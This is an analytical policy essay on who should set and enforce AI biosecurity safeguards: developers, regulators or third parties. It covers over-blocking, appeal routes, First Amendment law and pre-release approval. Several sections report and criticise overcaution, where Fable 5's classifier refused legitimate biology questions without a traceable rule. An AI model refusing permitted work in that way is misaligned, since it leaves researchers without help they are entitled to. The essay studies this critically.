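A developer knows its model before outsiders can use it, sees how people try to misuse it, and can change a safeguard without asking permission. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls two older arguments for leaving such decisions to companies. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits. The Collingridge dilemma is that people struggle to foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic feared that a binding law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so it asked only for transparency.

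Amodei has since changed his mind, but others still defend the companies' freedom to choose. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) treats a developer's safeguards as its own expression, which the US Constitution protects from the government. President Trump and the companies that signed the White House accord also left the details to the companies.

Anthropic revised its biology classifier much faster than the White House replaced its gain-of-function rules, which supports the claim that companies act faster. The evidence about companies' knowledge is mixed. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that scientists and policymakers lack a comprehensive understanding of how capable the leading models are. Developers understand their own models better, but Anthropic doesn't know how many attackers there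 are, and it left contractors' chats unfiltered for months.

Companies could also, in principle, keep a limit in place through several elections, whereas four successive US administrations have rewritten the rules on gain-of-function research. But competition can change a company's rules too. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it no longer wanted to stop while its rivals continued.

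### Objections to company control

In *Biosecure-LLM Framework*, Palmer, Potter and colleagues call AI developers "judge and jury" because they build the models, write the safety rules, enforce them and assess their own compliance. Drug companies, by contrast, are not allowed to approve their own drugs. Palmer and colleagues think developers' conflict of interest would exist even at a well-meaning company, and they expect constant pressure to loosen the rules, because safeguards use computing power, slow down answers and restrict abilities that customers pay for.

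With Fable 5, Anthropic erred in the other direction and blocked too much biology. This is likely because commercial pressure depends on which customers a safeguard annoys. Blocking biology let Anthropic release the model to everyone else sooner, and professional biologists were probably a small share of its users. A safeguard that annoyed most programmers would have hurt its business much more. Commercial interest can therefore make limits too tight for a minority of users as well as too loose for public safety.

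The threat of lawsuits also encourages over-blocking. Section 230, an American law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025), in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, cite a remark by Justice Neil Gorsuch at a Supreme Court hearing to argue that the law may not cover text an AI model writes. If a model helped an attacker, victims might sue its developer for negligence or for selling a defective product, but a cancer researcher whose question the model blocked would have no obvious claim.

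Each company also sets its own limits on which biology questions its models answer. OpenAI and Anthropic vet biologists separately, so a laboratory may get access to one company's models and not the other's. An attacker, meanwhile, can use the models of whichever developer is least careful. DNA suppliers had the same problem when most screened orders and some did not.

Palmer and colleagues also object that nobody can trace a typical refusal to a particular rule, which was true of Fable 5's notice. A biologist who doesn't know the rule can't show that the company misapplied it.

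### The case for public bodies

Weighing delayed medical research against the risk of catastrophe is a value judgement, and voters can remove a government that makes it badly but not Anthropic's board. Public bodies can also bind every developer to one rule, so that a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. Public bodies can use intelligence about who is trying to build weapons, and they can give people a right of appeal.

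Palmer and colleagues want to move control of the safety rules from developers to regulators, government agencies or trusted third parties. Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins and her co-authors made a narrower proposal in 2024, reported in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*. They wanted governments to evaluate models before release if they were trained on large amounts of biological data or on especially sensitive data, whether or not the developer had federal funding.

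The Fable 5 export order had few of these advantages, because Commerce had published no standard for it and gave Anthropic little chance to answer the evidence. In *On Fable and Export Controls*, AI Village accepts that states have a right to regulate their companies but asks for a "more grounded and transparent process". It also helped draft an open letter asking the government to reconsider the order.

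Critics of public bodies usually complain that they are slow. Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour government approval of AI models but worry that rulemaking may not keep up with the technology. They also think an agency would first need a new law from Congress, because US courts expect clear authority for such important decisions.

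Public bodies also struggle to define what they are restricting. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists are not enough when scientists can design new organisms fairly easily. But rules based on consequences, such as the 2026 gain-of-function policy, can be vague.

Companies may shape the rules meant to regulate them. Palmer and colleagues point out that AI developers have far more money, expertise and political access than a new regulator would have. They use this as an argument against company control, but it also weakens the case for a public body that has to hire from the same companies. When Amodei proposed binding rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted to "lock in its own dominance".

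A public rule also applies only within its own country, so a US rule would end competition between careful and careless American developers but would not affect foreign ones.

### Critics who expect too much regulation of biology

*Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, by an anonymous biologist, blamed Anthropic for inviting government intervention. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for a power to block models two days before the government used export law against the company's models. The biologist feared that officials would treat biology the same way, and thought such rules would delay access to advanced abilities by less than a year because Chinese models exist.

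The biologist also rejects Amodei's comparison with aircraft, arguing that air travel became cheaper and stayed safe after Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978. But that law freed fares and routes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept certifying aircraft, which is what Amodei wants to copy. The biologist's encryption example is better. The United States once listed encryption as a munition, and few people remember this because the controls didn't last. Someone who looks only at surviving regulations will therefore think regulators usually get it right.

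*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, a 2024 article from the think tank ITIF, criticised the early proposals as hasty. Experts had warned in 2023 that chatbots would make bioterrorism much easier, but RAND then found that the models of the time did not increase the risk, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. ITIF concluded that banning open models would have been a severe overreaction. It preferred biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

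Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that these findings are little guide to present danger. The fear of overreaction is better supported, but mainly for laboratory research. The NIH's pause in 2025 affected tuberculosis projects, whereas the broadest known limit on what AI models may answer about biology came from a company, Anthropic.

### Who decided in each case

The table compares who wrote the rule, applied it, checked it and heard complaints.

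| Case | Wrote the rule | Applied it | Checked it | Heard complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers, United States | No binding rule; the NSABB used its own framework | Authors and journals, on the NSABB's advice | Nobody clearly responsible | The NSABB |
| H5N1 paper, Netherlands | European Union | Dutch government | Nobody clearly responsible | Courts, which left the main question open |
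| Licence to hold a listed pathogen | Congress and federal regulators | CDC or the Department of Agriculture, after an FBI check | Government inspectors | The government, on written appeal |
| Gain-of-function policy, July 2026 | Executive branch | Scientist, institution and funding agency | Independent review body, by audit | No route stated |
| DNA screening policy, November 2026 | White House and NIST | DNA suppliers | NIST | Apparently no public route |
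| Biology block in Fable 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic's classifier | Anthropic | Anthropic, through a feedback button |
| OpenAI's vetted access | OpenAI | OpenAI, then the approved organisation | OpenAI | None in the published terms |
| Export order on Fable 5 | Commerce Department, without a published standard | Anthropic, by switching the models off | CAISI, according to Anthropic | Commerce, in private talks; one customer sued |
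| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Legislature sets the duties; each developer sets its own limits | Developer | Independent auditor | No route for users; only the attorney general can sue |

Only the pathogen licence combines a published rule, an outside check and a written appeal. Public bodies run it, but public control doesn't guarantee an appeal. Public bodies also wrote the gain-of-function policy, which states no route of appeal. A company could offer an appeal without waiting for a law. OpenAI, for example, could have staff who did not make the first decision review a refused application.

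### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, but it doesn't bind private companies. Anthropic can therefore refuse to discuss mitochondria without violating the constitutional rights of a biologist who asks about them. If a federal agency ordered Anthropic not to discuss mitochondria, the company could challenge the order in court.

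Scientists have sometimes chosen not to publish their findings. In 1940, physicists began withholding papers that might help Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb, and Leo Szilard was perhaps the first to do so. According to a history cited by Mark and Scher, one of these papers indicated that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got a wrong result from similar measurements and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The physicists had a common enemy and only a few papers to withhold, whereas AI developers compete for customers and answer questions from millions of people.

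In 1979 the US government tried to get a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the judge's own account, records that he temporarily stopped publication on 9 March, after hearing both sides. Later that month he replaced this order with a preliminary injunction. He said that a mistake in the magazine's favour could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted in Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*).

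The secret was already getting out. An investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found highly technical reports on hydrogen bombs in the Los Alamos laboratory's library, where the public could read them, according to EBSCO. The government reclassified the reports and closed the library. Physicists at another laboratory wrote to a senator listing public sources that revealed the alleged secret. The government classified that letter too, and seven newspapers printed it. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he issued a classified opinion that the defendants never got to read. The government then dropped the case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

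The case is weak support for a ban on dangerous biology. It shows that a judge may block publication when the feared harm is great enough, but no higher court ruled on Warren's decision. Warren could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons, while American officials had no such law for H5N1. The injunction delayed the magazine for months while the information spread elsewhere.

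In American law, a prior restraint is an order that stops speech in advance. Mark and Scher explain that courts presume a direct ban on publication unconstitutional unless the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They expect judges to tolerate a licensing scheme for releasing models more readily, because its procedures can protect the developer. A model's parameters may also get less protection than its answers. Mark and Scher liken the parameters to machine-readable software code, because people don't use billions of numbers to exchange ideas. In a 1999 case about encryption, a federal appeals court declined to treat such code as protected speech.

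Courts have not decided whether an AI system's answers are speech. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to face the question was "not prepared" to hold that they are, and that the parties then settled. Lyons himself thinks many of them are speech. Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, which would protect a biologist reading an answer even if the model has no rights. Salib (2024) disagrees and places AI outputs in categories of communication that the First Amendment protects less. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect a person who uses a model to express something, but not the model as a speaker.

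If Barthold and Lyons are right, the wording of a public rule will matter a great deal. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* explains that a law is more likely to survive a court challenge if it limits speech only incidentally, without targeting its content. For example, the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok unless the app's US operations left Chinese control, because the government had an interest in protecting Americans' data. An order not to answer questions about certain viruses would target content directly, whereas a duty to test every large model would not. But a regulator who then blocked a model because of the answers it might produce about viruses would come close to targeting content.

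The Fable 5 dispute raised the issue without settling it. The customer that sued argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some emergency sanctions. But as the Harvard Law Review points out, the Commerce Department had used a different statute, which lacks that exemption.

Free speech law might also protect a developer that blocks too many questions. According to the Civitas Institute, social media companies have argued that removing posts is an editorial choice, and a federal appeals court accepted that argument in ruling against a Florida law. Barthold applies the same reasoning to AI safeguards, citing the Supreme Court's later decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*. If courts agreed, a state that limited how many harmless biology questions a developer may block could lose a legal challenge.

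### Approval before release

Amodei wants the government to regulate advanced AI models as the FAA regulates aircraft. A qualified outsider would test each of the largest models for four dangers, including biological weapons, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed. The outsider could be a public agency or a private evaluator that the government authorises and inspects.

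Anthropic's legislative proposal (2026) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. These thresholds would exempt most small companies, which partly rebuts the charge that Anthropic wants to burden newcomers. Congress would name the dangers, but each developer would write and apply its own detailed safety rules. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, question the company and publish any disagreement with its conclusions.

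Anthropic also suggests ways to stop officials from abusing the power to block models. Officials might have to sue instead of imposing a penalty themselves, and an emergency restriction could end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Developers could ask for fast judicial review. If these rules had existed in June 2026, Commerce would have had to defend its order before a judge, and the order would have had an expiry date.

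One of these suggestions would give up a main advantage of public control by preventing the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. The agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. It could not act on intelligence about a foreign weapons programme unless the evaluator also had that intelligence and agreed about the risk. This would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but it would make the agency rely heavily on the evaluators' judgement.

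The proposal does little for biologists. The agency could penalise a developer for safeguards that were too weak, but apparently not for safeguards that blocked too much, and only the developer would have a right to challenge the agency's decisions. Aircraft certification doesn't have this problem, because the measures that make an aircraft safe don't keep most passengers from flying.

### Audited self-regulation

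Illinois and the White House accord both let developers write and apply their own limits, but have an outsider check them. Companies can still decide quickly, and the outside check makes it harder for them to ignore their own promises. But blocked users can still complain only to the company.

The main weakness is that developers usually choose who checks them. A California bill, SB 813, would have given them more reason to choose a lenient certifier, because a developer certified by an approved private organisation would have had a presumption in its favour if someone sued over harm from its model. Hopkins and colleagues warned that developers would look for the least strict certifier. Anthropic acknowledges the same danger, which it calls "evaluator shopping", and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Neither Illinois nor the accord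 assigns evaluators this way.

### A public standard that developers apply

Hopkins and colleagues would prefer a public body to write the standard. After taking public comments, CAISI would set out how to test a model's biological abilities and what safeguards the model needs. NIST would accredit private organisations to certify developers that met the standard, and developers would apply it day to day. A certificate would be strong evidence in court that a company had followed good practice, so the company should have less reason to block more questions than necessary.

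The proposal resembles the November policy on DNA screening, in which NIST sets the standard and suppliers decide on each order. It also addresses a staff shortage, because CAISI could not test many models itself without delaying their release. Small developers might benefit most, since they can't afford the tests that large companies run and could look negligent by comparison. The proposal gives users no way to appeal, but biologists could comment on the draft standard, and CAISI could include a limit on false positives.

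Palmer and colleagues would also take the day-to-day decisions away from developers. An independent body would control a filter between the user and the model. One part of the filter checks each request and another checks each answer, using rules tied to official lists of dangerous organisms and techniques. The filter records which rule it applied in a log that nobody can secretly alter. If it blocked a vaccine researcher's question, an appeal body could see why.

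Palmer and colleagues offer this as a proof of concept. It would share the weakness of other list-based systems, and a person running an open-weight model at home could leave the filter out.

### Committees like those that review laboratory work

A university committee can spend weeks on one proposal, so it couldn't review every question put to a chatbot, but it could decide which people and projects get vetted access. CEPI, the vaccine funder, has considered a similar approach for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a set of AI tools for responding to outbreaks. According to CEPI, participants at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 said that decisions about trusted users should depend on the context and respect equal access. They wanted "representative, transparent, and trusted" bodies to oversee those decisions.

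CEPI was still developing its arrangements, and apparently nobody has published a full design of this kind for commercial models. In one version, a public body would write the admission rules, and a committee of biologists, security experts and lay members would apply them. Developers would open accounts for the people the committee approved. Public auditors would check a sample of the committee's decisions, and a separate panel would hear appeals. If several developers accepted the same approval, a laboratory would have to apply only once, and no developer would need to see its research plans.

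NIH's committees on human genetic data are slow, which suggests that an AI committee would need deadlines. A university's own committee may favour its members' colleagues, and a small laboratory may have no committee. Regional committees would help with both of these problems.

### RAND's layered defence

Steph Guerra doesn't think any single safeguard will stop every attacker. She led RAND's study *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The study recommends nine measures, which Guerra told a RAND interviewer serve four purposes: to manage access to information, keep attackers from getting materials such as synthetic DNA, detect misuse early, and respond to an attack quickly enough to identify and deter those responsible. She thinks a model's safeguards would not slow a sophisticated state much, but that the state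 might fear being caught.

No single institution would make all four decisions. Developers would still run safeguards and vetted access, DNA suppliers would check orders, and governments would watch for outbreaks and trace attacks. RAND favours managed access over blanket bans, which would require someone to define precisely who counts as a legitimate user. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) includes a measure that would connect two of the layers by having someone check records of how a design came about before a supplier makes the DNA.

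If the later layers work, a developer can use a narrower biology classifier, because an attacker who gets an answer still has to obtain the DNA and avoid detection. This would help the honest researchers whom Fable 5 blocked. But the layers may fail together. A malicious scientist at a respected university could pass both OpenAI's vetting and a DNA supplier's customer check, since both rely partly on the university's name.
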